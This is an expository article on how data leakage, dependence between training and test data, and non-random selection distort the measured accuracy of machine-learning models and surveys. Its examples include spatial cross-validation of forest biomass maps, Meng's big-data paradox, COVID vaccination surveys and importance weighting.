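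A 2023 survey collected 22 papers from 17 fields that had found leakage, affecting 294 studies in total. By May 2024 the same researchers' running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 studies in 30 fields. Eleven of its 41 entries report dependence between training and test data, including a review of satellite imaging that found it in all 17 studies it examined. These figures do not show how common leakage is in machine learning overall, because the list contains only reviews that found errors. Many entries also concern other mistakes, such as having no test set.

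In *Beyond Perfect Scores*, Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026) describe how biomedical datasets often have many "units" from few "buckets", such as millions of cells from a few tens of mice, which makes such overlap likely. They write that an expert should decide whether such data are close enough to i.i.d., but that researchers often just assume they are. They also cite work on OCT scans, which image tissue in thin slices. Neighbouring slices are almost identical, and splitting the data by slice inflated accuracy by up to 30% compared with keeping each person's slices in the same set.

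They propose a check for data in which every unit in a bucket has the same label. Take ten strains of bacteria, five resistant to a drug and five not, with many images of each:

1. Train and test a model on the true labels, and record its accuracy.
2. Reassign the labels among the strains at random. All images of one strain still share a label, but the two groups no longer mean anything.
3. Train and test again, and repeat this for the other possible groupings. With ten strains there are 252.
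4. Calculate the share of groupings that score at least as high as the true one. This share is the *p-value*.

If the model scores as well on meaningless groups as on the real ones, its high accuracy is no evidence that it can detect resistance. It may only be recognising strains.

Wadduwage and colleagues tried this on pictures of handwritten digits, treating each digit as a bucket. A small network separated 0–4 from 5–9 with about 99% accuracy, although no visual feature distinguishes the two groups. More than 90% of the groupings scored at least as high, presumably because a network that recognises each digit can learn any grouping. When the researchers created a real difference by rotating the digits in one group by 45 degrees, the p-value fell to 0.008. On a real resistance task with ten strains, a model reached 72% accuracy with a p-value of 0.31.

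In another test, a model distinguished antibiotic-resistant from ordinary *Staphylococcus aureus* by how the bacteria scatter laser light. It was 80% accurate, with a p-value of 0.8. The paper concludes from this and similar results from two other models that the measurements contain no sign of resistance. That conclusion is too strong because the data came from only five strains, two resistant and three not. There are only ten ways to divide them into groups of those sizes, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.1. Even a perfect signal could not have passed the usual threshold of 0.05, however many times each strain was measured.

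### Related proteins and similar drugs

A researcher can usually look up which patient or mouse a sample came from. Proteins are also related to one another, as are drugs, but often nobody has recorded how. Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refnd* that proteins with a common ancestor tend to have similar sequences and functions, and that chemists who discover an active molecule usually make many variants of it. A random split puts some of these relatives in the training set and others in the test set.

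Their program infers the relationships from similarity. It links peptides (short chains of amino acids) whose sequences are more than about 50% identical, and puts each tightly linked group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. It then deletes any training peptide that is still linked to a test peptide. Lavertu and colleagues tried it on 11,059 peptides with known strength against the bacterium *E. coli*. Models scored lower under this split than under a random split or one made with an older clustering program. The lower scores measure performance on a harder task, predicting the strength of peptides from families absent from the training set, though a lower score isn't automatically a more accurate one.

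Drug researchers also use models to predict how tightly a small molecule, or *ligand*, will bind to a protein. They commonly train on the PDBbind database and test on a separate benchmark, CASF. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) found that 49% of the protein–ligand pairs in CASF had a close match in PDBbind. To test how well copying alone would perform, they wrote a program that predicts binding strength by averaging the values for the five most similar training pairs. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured values, competitive with some published deep-learning models. After the researchers removed the close matches and reduced repetition in the training data, the correlation fell to 0.65.

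They also retrained two published models on the cleaned data; one lost much of its accuracy and the other lost less. Graber and colleagues note that some earlier models did about as well on CASF even when researchers withheld all information about the protein, or all information about the ligand. Those predictions could not have relied on how the two fit together. Near-copies affect random splits of PDBbind too, since almost half of its training pairs belong to clusters of similar pairs.

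Removing the overlap requires deciding what counts as similar. *HonestAffinity* (2026) cites drops of 0.10 to 0.20 in correlation for several published models on Leak-Proof PDBBind, a stricter split of the database. But that split still allows ligands in different parts to have a similarity of up to 0.99, where 1 means identical, according to the *Addendum* to a paper on DataSAIL, a program for splitting datasets. *PepBenchmark* (2026) found that splitting peptides by overall similarity usually gave a harder test than a random split, but scores went up on some datasets. It attributes the increases to short fragments shared by otherwise dissimilar peptides.

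Some similarities between training and test data hardly affect a model's score. *A Large-Scale Dataset and Benchmark* (2026) varied the maximum similarity between training and test ligands from 8% to 59%, and one model's score for predicting whether a protein and a ligand bind stayed between 82.5% and 83.6%. Similarity between proteins had a larger effect. To choose a good split, a researcher therefore needs some idea of which similarities a model could exploit.

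### Neighbouring places on a map

Places near each other also tend to be alike, which geographers call *spatial autocorrelation*. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) studied its effect on maps of forest biomass, the weight of living trees per hectare. Scientists use these maps to estimate how much carbon forests store. The researchers combined inventories of 11.8 million trees in central Africa into squares one kilometre wide and had 28,225 squares left after filtering. A model predicted the biomass of each square from 36 variables, including climate, terrain and the light that the forest reflects to satellites.

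Under random ten-fold cross-validation, the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass (R²) was 0.53, and the typical error was 19% of the average biomass. Ploton and colleagues then grouped the squares into 44 clusters, each at most 150 km across, and held out one cluster at a time. R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 26%. Predicting the average biomass of the training data for every square would have given an error of 27.7%, so the 36 variables contributed very little.

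They also tested single squares after deleting all training squares within a chosen distance:

| Distance cleared around the test square | R² |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| About 50 km | about 0.15 |
| More than 100 km | almost 0 |

Biomass in this forest is correlated over distances of up to about 120 km, so a random test square nearly always had informative neighbours in the training set. A model given only each square's coordinates did about as well as the full model at every distance. The 36 variables were also enough to locate a square to within about 25 km. The full model was therefore probably using them to locate each square and predicting its biomass from that of its neighbours. This is a reasonable way to fill small gaps between measurements, but it doesn't help in a forest with no measurements.

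Analysts often check whether a model's errors are correlated between neighbouring places, but this check would have missed the problem. After random cross-validation, the errors showed no spatial pattern, because the model had already fitted the spatial pattern in the data.

### Splitting by group, place or time

The usual remedy is to hold out whole groups, regions or periods instead of single records. Keevers explains the choice with data on students' marks, which depend on both the student and the school. Holding out one student at a time estimates how well a model will predict the marks of new students at schools in the training data, while holding out one school at a time estimates how well it will predict marks at new schools. A random split can mix these two estimates, in proportions that depend on how the data were collected.

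A random split also ignores the order of the data in time. If it puts Tuesday's hospital admissions in the test set and Monday's and Wednesday's in the training set, the model only has to estimate a day between two in its training data. In use, it must predict tomorrow's admissions without data from the day after. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore require that no test case be older than the training data when a model is meant to predict the future.

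| What the developer holds out | What the score estimates |
|---|---|
| Random records | Performance on more records from the same sources, in the same proportions |
| Whole patients | Performance on new patients at the same hospitals |
| Whole hospitals | Performance at other hospitals, if they resemble the ones held out |
| Whole regions | Performance in places far from any measurement |
| The most recent period | Performance in the near future, if conditions stay similar |

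These splits deal with dependence, but they don't change who entered the dataset. In the two-hospital example, a developer who holds out whole patients will still find that the model is right about 90% of the time, because most of the held-out patients still come from hospital A. Holding out each hospital in turn would show whether a model trained at one works at the other, but not how often the final model, trained on both, will be right in the target population. Results from two hospitals are also weak evidence of how well a model will perform at a hundred others.

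A split by time has a similar limit, since it can only reveal changes that happened before data collection ended. Google Flu Trends estimated flu activity from internet searches, and in 2007 its estimates closely matched official US figures. Between 2009 and 2012, its estimates of the timing and size of outbreaks were inaccurate. The exact cause is unclear, but Keevers suspects that the search engine and people's habits had changed, and recommends that developers keep monitoring a model after release.

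### Can a spatial test be too hard?

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021), Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues reject the remedy that Ploton and colleagues used. They define a map's accuracy by its errors over all its cells, both near measured points and far from them. Suppose half the cells are near, with an average error of 20 tonnes per hectare, and half are far, with an average error of 60. The average for the whole map is 40. If the measured points lie in tight clusters, random cross-validation tests only predictions near measured points and gives an error of about 20, while a test that excludes training points within a wide area around each test point gives about 60.

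Their preferred method is to draw new test cells at random from the whole map and measure them. Some of these cells will lie next to training points, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because a random draw picks near and far cells in proportion to how common they are on the map. The method also doesn't require a model of how biomass varies from place to place.

To compare the methods, Wadoux and colleagues treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth. They drew 500 cells as training data, built a new map from them, and compared each method's estimate of the typical error with the actual error over all cells. They did this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns. The lottery method was unbiased for all three patterns. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training cells were spread evenly or at random over the area, but it underestimated the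 error when they were clustered. Both forms of spatial cross-validation overestimated the error, and the version that clears an area around each test point overestimated it greatly in every case.

This is a strong argument against using spatial cross-validation by default, but it does not justify trusting the R² of 0.53 in central Africa. The measurements there came from 113 logging concessions, which form dense clusters with large unmeasured areas between them. In the Amazon simulation, such clustering made random cross-validation too optimistic. The objection also does not undermine the figures for different distances, because they are not estimates of a single accuracy for the whole map. A reader can still use them to judge how far from a measurement the predictions remain useful. Ploton and colleagues had also discarded test squares with conditions outside the range of the remaining training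 data, so unfamiliar climates or terrain probably explain little of the fall in accuracy.

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, repeated the Amazon simulation with additional sampling patterns. To make the test as hard as the prediction task, they recommend choosing folds so that the distances from test points to the nearest training point match the distances from the map's cells to the nearest measurement. With evenly spread data this comes close to a random split, and with clustered data it resembles a spatial one. The method gave reliable estimates except when the model had to predict for an entirely new region. In that case, even the harder spatial split overestimated the model's accuracy. They advise limiting both the map and its stated accuracy in such cases to places that resemble the training data.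 They agree with Wadoux and colleagues that only a probability sample of the mapped area gives an unbiased estimate. Many ecologists don't have such a sample because they work with large databases of observations that others collected for other purposes.

### The argument against withheld test sets

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that developers of image classifiers usually cannot list the possible images and draw from them at random, as a forester can with the cells of a map, and that this undermines testing on withheld images altogether. Dataset makers typically choose some classes, decide how many images they want in each, and fill the quotas from search engines or with a camera. Survey researchers call this *quota sampling*. It gives reliable estimates only under several conditions. One is that selection within each quota is close to random, which is unlikely when the images are the top results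 of a search.

If easy images are more likely to enter the dataset, the test score is too high. Researchers cannot tell from the dataset alone how strongly an image's chance of entering it is related to the model's chance of getting that image right, because they would need to know how the model does on the images left out. Without further assumptions, the worst-case error is too large to be informative, and collecting more images does not reduce it. Statistical corrections need outside information that rarely exists for images, and they cannot represent images that had no chance of selection, such as those nobody put online. Datasets that balance lighting or skin tone control only the factors their makers thought of. Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that "there is little statistical foundation for evaluating models using withheld test sets".

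They restrict this conclusion to uses where someone must show that the failure rate is below a set limit. The strictest grade in one international standard for safety equipment allows one failure in 10,000 uses. A developer could show with 95% confidence that a model meets this limit by testing it on about 30,000 randomly drawn images without a failure. Suppose instead that all the test images show daylight scenes, 1% of real use happens at night, and the model fails on 5% of night images. Night scenes alone then cause five failures in 10,000 uses, five times the limit, even if the model passes every daylight test. In an app that sorts holiday photographs, the same omission would change accuracy by about 0.05 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice.

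The worst case also assumes that the developer knows almost nothing about the data. If a developer knows that a model is 95% accurate at one hospital and 70% at the other, its accuracy for any mix of their patients must be between those figures. A useless worst-case bound means that a test score has no guarantee, but it isn't evidence that the score is badly wrong. Goldman and Tsotsos go on to say that estimates of performance are "likely far away from the true performance", but to support that claim they need evidence from models tested on other data as well as the bound.

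Some researchers recommend judging a model by how it reaches its decisions, such as whether it recognises a ship from the ship itself or from the water around it. This can expose a bad shortcut that a test score does not reveal. But an inspector still has to choose which decisions to examine, and if these all come from the same collection of images, the inspector may never see situations where the model fails.

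## How large an error can slightly non-random selection cause?

Goldman and Tsotsos's worst case puts no limit on how strongly selection can favour easy images. A developer would rather know how much error a given amount of selection produces. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for this error in any average, including the share of a town's residents who exercise and the accuracy of a model.

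### Three factors in the error

Suppose a dataset contains n of the N cases in a population, so the fraction included is f = n/N. G is the quantity of interest, for example 1 for a resident who exercises and 0 for one who does not. As before, S is 1 for cases in the dataset and 0 for the rest. E denotes the average over all N cases.

1. The population mean is E[G]. The sample mean is the total of G over the cases with S = 1, divided by the number of those cases, which equals E[SG] / E[S].
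2. Subtracting gives (E[SG] − E[S] × E[G]) / E[S]. The numerator is the covariance of S and G, and the denominator is f.
3. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Since S is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing this by f leaves √((1 − f)/f).

The result is

sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of G in the population, and ρ is the *data defect correlation*, the correlation between G and being in the dataset, computed across the population. The middle factor depends only on the fraction of the population in the dataset.

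The imaginary pick is only a way of writing averages, so nobody has to assume that anything happened by chance. Meng (2022), in *Building Representative Miniatures out of Non-representative Big Data*, states only one assumption, that the sampled cases belong to the target population. For example, a sample that included a toad would violate this assumption if the target population were cats and dogs.

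For the town's 1,000 volunteers, f is 1%, which makes the middle factor 9.95, and σ is 0.49. The error was 20 percentage points, so the correlation was 0.041. Many researchers would call a correlation that small negligible.

### A correlation of 0.005

Meng's main example is the US presidential election of 2016. Using a large online survey, Meng estimated that the correlation between responding and planning to vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. Now suppose somebody has answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, which is Meng's rough guess at the most that all the late polls together could have reached. If voters are evenly split, σ is 0.5 and the size of the error is

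0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5 = 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points.

The *effective sample size* is the size of the simple random sample that would be equally accurate. A random sample of m people has a typical error of σ/√m. Setting this equal to the error in the formula gives

m = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²) = 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025) ≈ 400.

So 2.3 million answers are about as accurate as 400 from randomly chosen people. Population size does not appear in this calculation, so with the same f and ρ, 23 million answers from a population ten times as large would also be equivalent to about 400.

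If anything, the comparison understates the big dataset's disadvantage. An estimate from a random sample of 400 is as likely to be too high as too low, so averaging the estimates from many such samples removes most of the error. Averaging doesn't help when datasets share the same selection, because their errors are all in the same direction.

A correlation of 0.005 is larger than it looks. Meng shows that it corresponds here to a response rate of about 0.95% among Trump's supporters and 1.05% among everyone else, which means supporters were nearly 10% less likely to respond. When 1% of an evenly split population responds, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.10 even if every respondent backs the same candidate. The ratio between two groups' chances of entering the data is a better guide than the correlation to whether selection is slight.

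In a simple random sample, the average of ρ² is 1/(N − 1), so the correlation shrinks as the population grows. Meng's *law of large populations* is that if the correlation stays fixed instead, the error is √(N − 1) × ρ times the standard error of a random sample of the same size, or about 76 standard errors for US voters. The mathematics is right, but in practice something other than the correlation may stay fixed. If one group is always 10% less likely to respond, the error is 2.5 points in both a town and a country, and the correlation changes with the share of people who respond. How the correlation scales with population size in practice is an open problem, according to Meng.

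### Confidence intervals around the wrong value

The usual margin of error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the error from selection does not shrink at all if each group keeps responding at the same relative rate. In the election example the true share is 50%, but the estimates centre on 47.5%:

| People who respond | Usual 95% margin | Intervals that contain the true 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | ±5 points | 83% |
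| 2,500 | ±2 points | 29% |
| 10,000 | ±1 point | about 0.1% |
| 2.3 million | ±0.06 points | effectively none |

Meng calls this the *Big Data Paradox*: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." With 400 people, chance variation makes the interval wide enough to include the truth most of the time, whereas with 2.3 million the interval is narrow and precisely describes the kind of people who respond rather than the whole population.

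A dataset can still be so large that selection hardly matters. With a correlation of 0.05, data on 99% of a population are as accurate as a random sample of about 39,600. But data on half the population, 115 million people in the case of US voters, are only as accurate as a random sample of 400. Accuracy therefore does not improve steadily as a dataset grows, though *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, describes how tempting it is to infer from the 99% case that it should.

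Meng began by asking whether to trust a random survey of 1% of the population, to which 60% of those invited respond, or administrative records that cover 80% of the population without any random selection. By the formula, the records are more accurate unless their correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. If they cover only half the population, the factor falls to 13. For US voters, Meng supposes that non-response has made the survey's correlation five times what a random draw would typically produce. The records are then more accurate as long as their correlation is below 0.0068 at 80% coverage, or below 0.0034 at 50%. A correlation of 0.005, as in the election data, would therefore make the records the better choice at 80% coverage but not at 50%.

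### Three surveys of vaccination

The correlation is usually unknown, because finding it requires the true average. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception, since the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, published in *Nature* in 2021, compared that count with three online surveys of how many adults had received a first dose:

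| | Delphi–Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | About 250,000 a week | About 75,000 every two weeks | About 1,000 per wave |
| Whom it could invite | Active Facebook users | Households whose email address or mobile number the Census Bureau had, about 81% of those on its address list | A panel recruited by post from randomly drawn addresses |
| Main weighting variables | Age, gender, state | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size | Age, gender, education, race, income, region, and party in some waves |
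| Overestimate in May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |
| Overestimate if the CDC count was off by 5% | 14–20 points | 11–17 points | 1–7 points |

The CDC revises its vaccination counts as late reports arrive, so Bradley and colleagues used the version of 26 May 2021 for the whole period from January. They also repeated the analysis assuming that the count was still 5% or 10% too high or too low. None of the surveys had used the count to adjust its answers.

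The 95% confidence intervals from Axios–Ipsos contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Household Pulse intervals were so narrow that they missed it in almost every wave. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on the published chart and had practically no chance of containing the true figure.

In April 2021, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10. A random sample of 10 people typically misses a 50% share by about 16 points. By May, the Household Pulse's effective sample size was less than 1% of its nominal size. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) reports a median effective size of 859 for Axios–Ipsos between February and mid-May, and a median correlation of only 0.008 in the Facebook survey.

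### Why the smallest survey did best

The Facebook survey invited a random sample of Facebook users, but most of them did not respond. Axios–Ipsos drew its panel from postal addresses and gave members without internet access a tablet and a connection.

People with no education beyond high school make up 39% of US adults. Before weighting, they were 35% of respondents in a March wave of Axios–Ipsos, but only 19% in the Facebook survey and 14% in the Household Pulse. They were also less likely to be vaccinated. In the Household Pulse, 39% of them had received a dose, compared with 67% of people with postgraduate degrees. The Facebook survey did not weight for education or race. Even after weighting, people with no education beyond high school were only 21% of its sample, and Black adults' share of the sample was half their share of the population.

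Better weights alone would not have removed the large surveys' errors. The Household Pulse corrected for both education and race and was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted the March wave of Axios–Ipsos by age and gender alone, roughly as the Facebook survey did. With those weights, Axios–Ipsos overestimated vaccination by 2 points, while the Facebook survey overestimated it by 11 points at the time. So most of Axios–Ipsos's advantage came from whom it had recruited. Its 21 offline members explain little of that advantage, since removing them raised the estimate by half a point. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the large surveys also had too few rural residents and an unrepresentative mix of party supporters, but neither survey asked which party people supported.

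Small size did not in itself make a survey more accurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two also missed the official figure. Random selection does not guarantee accuracy either. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von Glasenapp, 2025) compared 34 German surveys of people aged 18 to 59 with official vaccination records. The median error was 9.8 points, and 29 surveys differed from the records by more than chance would explain. Random surveys that combined two ways of answering, such as paper and web, did best, with a typical error of 4 points. But every random survey done only by telephone or only online overestimated vaccination, while some non-random web surveys did well.

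### What the Facebook survey could measure

Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani helped to run the Facebook survey at Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group. In a reply to an earlier draft of the *Nature* paper, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, agree that the survey overestimated vaccination. They object to judging it by that number, because they had designed it to detect local outbreaks and follow trends. (Bradley and colleagues answer that the survey's team had nevertheless published estimates of the overall rate.)

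The draft put the survey's effective sample size at 20. Reinhart and Tibshirani point out that 20 people cannot rank 50 states by vaccination rate, which was one of the uses they had in mind for the survey. In simulations, a random sample needed nearly 4,000 people to match the accuracy of the survey's ranking on 27 March 2021, which was close to the survey's worst date. In other weeks, it needed between 15,000 and more than 70,000.

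They also show that the correlation can rise while people's response behaviour stays the same. Suppose half of all adults respond to the survey 2% of the time. The other half respond 0.5% of the time and are half as likely to be vaccinated. The first group then supplies 80% of the answers. When 20% of the first group has had a dose, the true overall rate is 15% and the survey estimate is 18%. When 80% of the first group has had a dose, the true rate is 60% and the estimate is 72%. The error has grown from 3 points to 12 and the correlation has nearly tripled, although nobody's chance of responding has changed. Bradley and colleagues accept that the correlation can rise in this way. A rising correlation therefore does not show that a survey is getting worse at reaching people.

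Yang and colleagues found that the Facebook survey's median effective sample size was 15 for the overall vaccination rate, about 2,000 for the gap between women and men, and 10,113 for the change from one week to the next. Subtracting one week's estimate from the next cancels most of the error they share.

Even so, the survey was not fully reliable as a measure of trends. The median error in the weekly change was 0.7 points, while the true rate was rising by a little over 3 points a week. A random sample of 10,000 would make errors of that size in both directions, and they would not build up over the months. The survey's errors mostly went the same way, so they accumulated. Bradley and colleagues found that it overstated the speed of the vaccination campaign, with an error that grew from a few points in January to 17 in May. The survey was therefore good for detecting that vaccination had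 sped up in a given week, but poor for measuring the total increase since winter.

Yang and colleagues found a larger error in India. The Facebook survey there collected about 25,000 answers a week and overestimated vaccination by an average of 37 percentage points, compared with 14 points for a telephone survey of 2,700 people. The median effective sample size was 2 for the Facebook survey and 9 for the telephone survey. About 74% of the weighted Facebook sample had a college education, compared with 13% of Indian adults.

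Selection bias seems to have been stronger in the Indian survey than in the American one, even though the Indian correlation, 0.004, was only half as large. Yang and colleagues conclude the opposite from the correlations, but the Indian survey reached a far smaller share of its population, which lowers the correlation for any given imbalance between groups. If everyone answered truthfully, the average figures imply that the weighted Indian sample overrepresented vaccinated adults relative to unvaccinated ones by a factor of nearly five, compared with about 1.6 for the American sample.

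#### False answers

The formula assumes that every answer is true. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine an interviewer who visits a random sample and is so intimidating that everybody claims to be vaccinated. Only half the population is vaccinated, so the formula gives a large correlation even though selection was perfectly random. They also imagine a survey that only vaccinated people complete, in which half misread the question and answer backwards. The result is 50%, which happens to be right, so the formula gives a correlation near zero despite the extreme selection.

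Something milder may have happened in the real surveys. The two large ones asked people whether they had had a vaccine. Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, and the possible answers included "Yes, I have received the vaccine" and separate options for a vaccinated relative or acquaintance. Unvaccinated people who were reluctant to answer No could therefore truthfully answer Yes if they knew someone vaccinated. Nobody had given both versions to comparable groups, so the effect of the wording is unknown. The shortage of less-educated respondents would have pushed the Facebook estimate up even if everyone had answered truthfully. But an effective sample size below 10 reflects the survey's total error, an unknown part of which may be due to false answers.

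### The same formula for a model's mistakes

A model's error rate is also an average, so the formula applies to it. Let L be the *loss* on each case, a number that measures how bad the model's prediction is. In the simplest version, L is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. For a fixed model,

average loss in the test data − average loss in the population = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where ρ is now the correlation between being in the test data and the loss, and σ is the standard deviation of the loss.

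Höltgen and Williamson propose using Meng's formula this way, but they apply it to the difference between the true value and the prediction instead of the loss. Loss measures accuracy better, because predictions that are too high and too low can cancel when the differences are averaged. Their printed equation also subtracts the two averages in the opposite order, which reverses the sign.

In the earlier example of two hospitals, the model made mistakes on 10% of the test scans and 25% of the scans in the target population. If the test scans are 1% of that population, the correlation between a scan being in the test data and the model getting it wrong is −0.035. This weak tendency for difficult scans to be left out was enough to make the test error rate less than half the true rate.

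Under the formula, a skewed dataset does no harm when the correlation is zero. This would happen if the model were right on 85% of scans at both hospitals, and difficult scans at each were as likely to enter the test data as easy ones. The test score would then be correct even with 80% of the scans from the wrong hospital.

The correlation therefore depends on the model as well as the dataset, so test data that gave an accurate score for an old model may give a wrong one for a new model that makes different mistakes. Comparisons between models can be more reliable than the scores, for the same reason that the Facebook survey measured weekly changes better than levels. If two models tend to fail on the same scans, much of the error in their scores cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. It doesn't cancel if one model is much better at the kind of scan missing from the test data.

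As Goldman and Tsotsos's argument implies, a developer cannot calculate ρ from the test data alone. Otherwise, the formula would give the exact error without any knowledge of the cases left out. Unlike the CDC, which had a full count of vaccine doses, a developer seldom has a full count of a model's mistakes to compare with. Getting an estimate requires labelling at least a small random sample from the target population.

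Meng suggests taking a plausible range for ρ from similar studies whose true result later became known. For example, the value of ρ in 2016 election polls might suggest a range for polls in 2020. This is risky because, as the two-group example shows, the correlation changes with the quantity measured even when response behaviour doesn't. For a model, the borrowed value would have to come from a similar dataset and a model with similar weaknesses. It can show how wrong a test score might plausibly be, but it can't be used to correct the score.

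The formula also applies only to averages, so it can't be used to estimate a model's worst mistake. Meng notes that nobody has yet worked out a general counterpart for quantities such as a population's maximum. Because the formula assumes the model is fixed, it describes how selection distorts a test but not how training on the same skewed data changes what the model learns.

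## Which kinds of selection can be corrected afterwards?

Meng's formula gives the size of a selection error but no way to remove it. Whether anyone can remove it depends on why some cases were likelier than others to enter the dataset. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, distinguishes four situations:

| What selection depends on | Example | Can a developer correct it? |
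|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | A lottery picks the scans | There is nothing to correct |
| Only recorded features (X) | One hospital digitised its archive earlier, and each record names its hospital | Yes, with weights, if every kind of case had some chance of entering |
| Only the label (Y) | A clinic keeps more files on infected patients than on healthy ones | Yes, with outside knowledge of the sampling rates or of how common each label is |
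| Features and label together, or something unrecorded | A loan officer goes by an applicant's manner | Only with outside information or further assumptions |

Statisticians who study missing data call selection on recorded features "missing at random". The name is misleading, because some kinds of cases may be much more likely than others to enter the dataset. Zadrozny considers this kind of selection the most important in practice and argues that assuming it, even where it doesn't hold exactly, is more realistic than assuming no selection at all.

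### Weighting by recorded features

The formula that links the dataset to the population also works in reverse. Solving it for the population distribution gives

P(X, Y) = P(X, Y | S = 1) × P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | X, Y).

If selection depends only on the features, P(S = 1 | X, Y) is the same as P(S = 1 | X), and the last factor becomes

w(x) = P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | x).

The *importance weight* of a case with features x is the average chance of entering the dataset divided by the chance for cases with those features. A case half as likely as average to enter gets a weight of 2, so it also stands in for a similar case that is missing. Multiplying each case's loss by its weight and averaging over the dataset gives the average loss in the population, apart from chance error. A developer can use the weights to correct a test score, or in training to make mistakes on under-represented cases count for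 more.

The method has two conditions:

- Among cases with the same features, selection must not depend on the label as well.
- Every kind of case in the target population must have had some chance of entering the dataset.

In the example of two hospitals, A supplied 80% of the test scans but only 20% of those in the target population, so each of its scans gets a weight of 20/80 = 0.25. Each scan from B gets 80/20 = 4. The weighted accuracy is

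0.8 × 0.25 × 95% + 0.2 × 4 × 70% = 75%,

which is the right answer. The correction costs precision, because the result now depends mostly on the 2,000 scans from B. A formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish gives the number of equally weighted cases with about the same precision:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 10,000² / 32,500 ≈ 3,100.

The margin of error is therefore about 1.5 points, compared with 0.8 for 10,000 scans drawn at random from the population. If B had supplied only 100 of the 10,000 scans, each of those 100 would have a weight of 80, and the whole test would be as precise as one using about 160 random scans.

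Kish's formula counts only chance variation, whereas the effective sample sizes calculated from Meng's formula also include bias. Suppose hospital B digitised only its mild cases. The model is right on 70% of those but on only 50% of B's severe cases, which make up half its scans, so its true accuracy at B is 60%. Weighting by hospital still gives 75%, with the same margin of 1.5 points, but the true figure is

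0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%.

The weights correct the mix of hospitals but not the mix of cases within each hospital. Adding severity to the weights would not help, because the dataset contains no severe scans from hospital B to weight more heavily.

### Estimating the weights

The hospital weights were easy to calculate because the developer knew each hospital's share of the target population. With many features, developers usually have to estimate the chance of selection. Zadrozny's method uses a sample of cases from the whole population, which must include their features but doesn't need their labels. The developer marks which cases entered the dataset and trains a second classifier to predict S from X.

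Zadrozny tested the correction on a charity's donation records, where the average gift was 15.62. A simulated selection kept 90% of donors with higher incomes and 30% of those with lower incomes. Over 1,000 repetitions, the plain average of the selected gifts was consistently too high, because richer donors gave more. The weighted averages centred on 15.62 and varied slightly more than the plain averages. This is the method's best case, since Zadrozny set the selection probabilities and so knew them exactly.

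Some learning methods may not need weighted training data. Zadrozny calls a method *local* if, given enough data, its output depends only on P(Y | X), which doesn't change when cases are selected by their features. The output of a *global* method also depends on how common each kind of case is. Zadrozny trained several methods on census records in which people under 30 were nine times as likely to be selected as older people, then tested them on unselected records. For logistic regression, the harm from selection shrank as the training set grew. For naive Bayes, a simple method that treats features as independent once the label is known, the error rate rose as the biased training set grew. Decision trees did well, although Zadrozny had classed them as global.

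The result for logistic regression holds only if the model has the right form. If a developer fits a straight line to a curved relationship, the line must be wrong somewhere, and the mix of training cases determines where. Even a local method needs weights in testing, because a test score is an average over the whole population. Zadrozny therefore considers the correction more important in evaluation than in training.

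A model can perform worse with poorly estimated weights than with none. Cortes and colleagues compared two ways of estimating weights on nine datasets, using simulated selection that depended only on features. One method groups similar cases and counts what share of each group entered the dataset. The other, *kernel mean matching*, chooses weights that make the average features of the training data match those of unlabelled cases from the population. Compared with no weights, grouping reduced the prediction error on all nine datasets, but kernel mean matching increased it on four. On data about Californian house prices, the error was 0.395 without weights, 0.360 with the true weights, 0.375 with grouping and 0.595 with kernel mean matching. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

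These tests favoured correction, because for each dataset Cortes and colleagues tried ten selection patterns and reported the one where the true weights helped most. In their theory, the error from estimating weights by counting shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of unlabelled cases of the rarest kind in the training data, so a million common cases don't make up for having only three of a rare kind. Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, warn of large estimation errors when selection is strong and labelled data are scarce. They propose a classifier that guards against the worst case instead of relying on weights.

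### Selection on the label

Developers sometimes deliberately select training examples by their label. *Sampling Bias Correction for Supervised Machine Learning* (Sklar, 2022) gives the example of a program that learns to recognise lions from 2,000 pictures with lions and 400,000 without. To save computing time, the developer keeps every picture with a lion and a random quarter of the others. This loses little information, but a program trained on the remaining pictures will overestimate the chance that a picture contains a lion.

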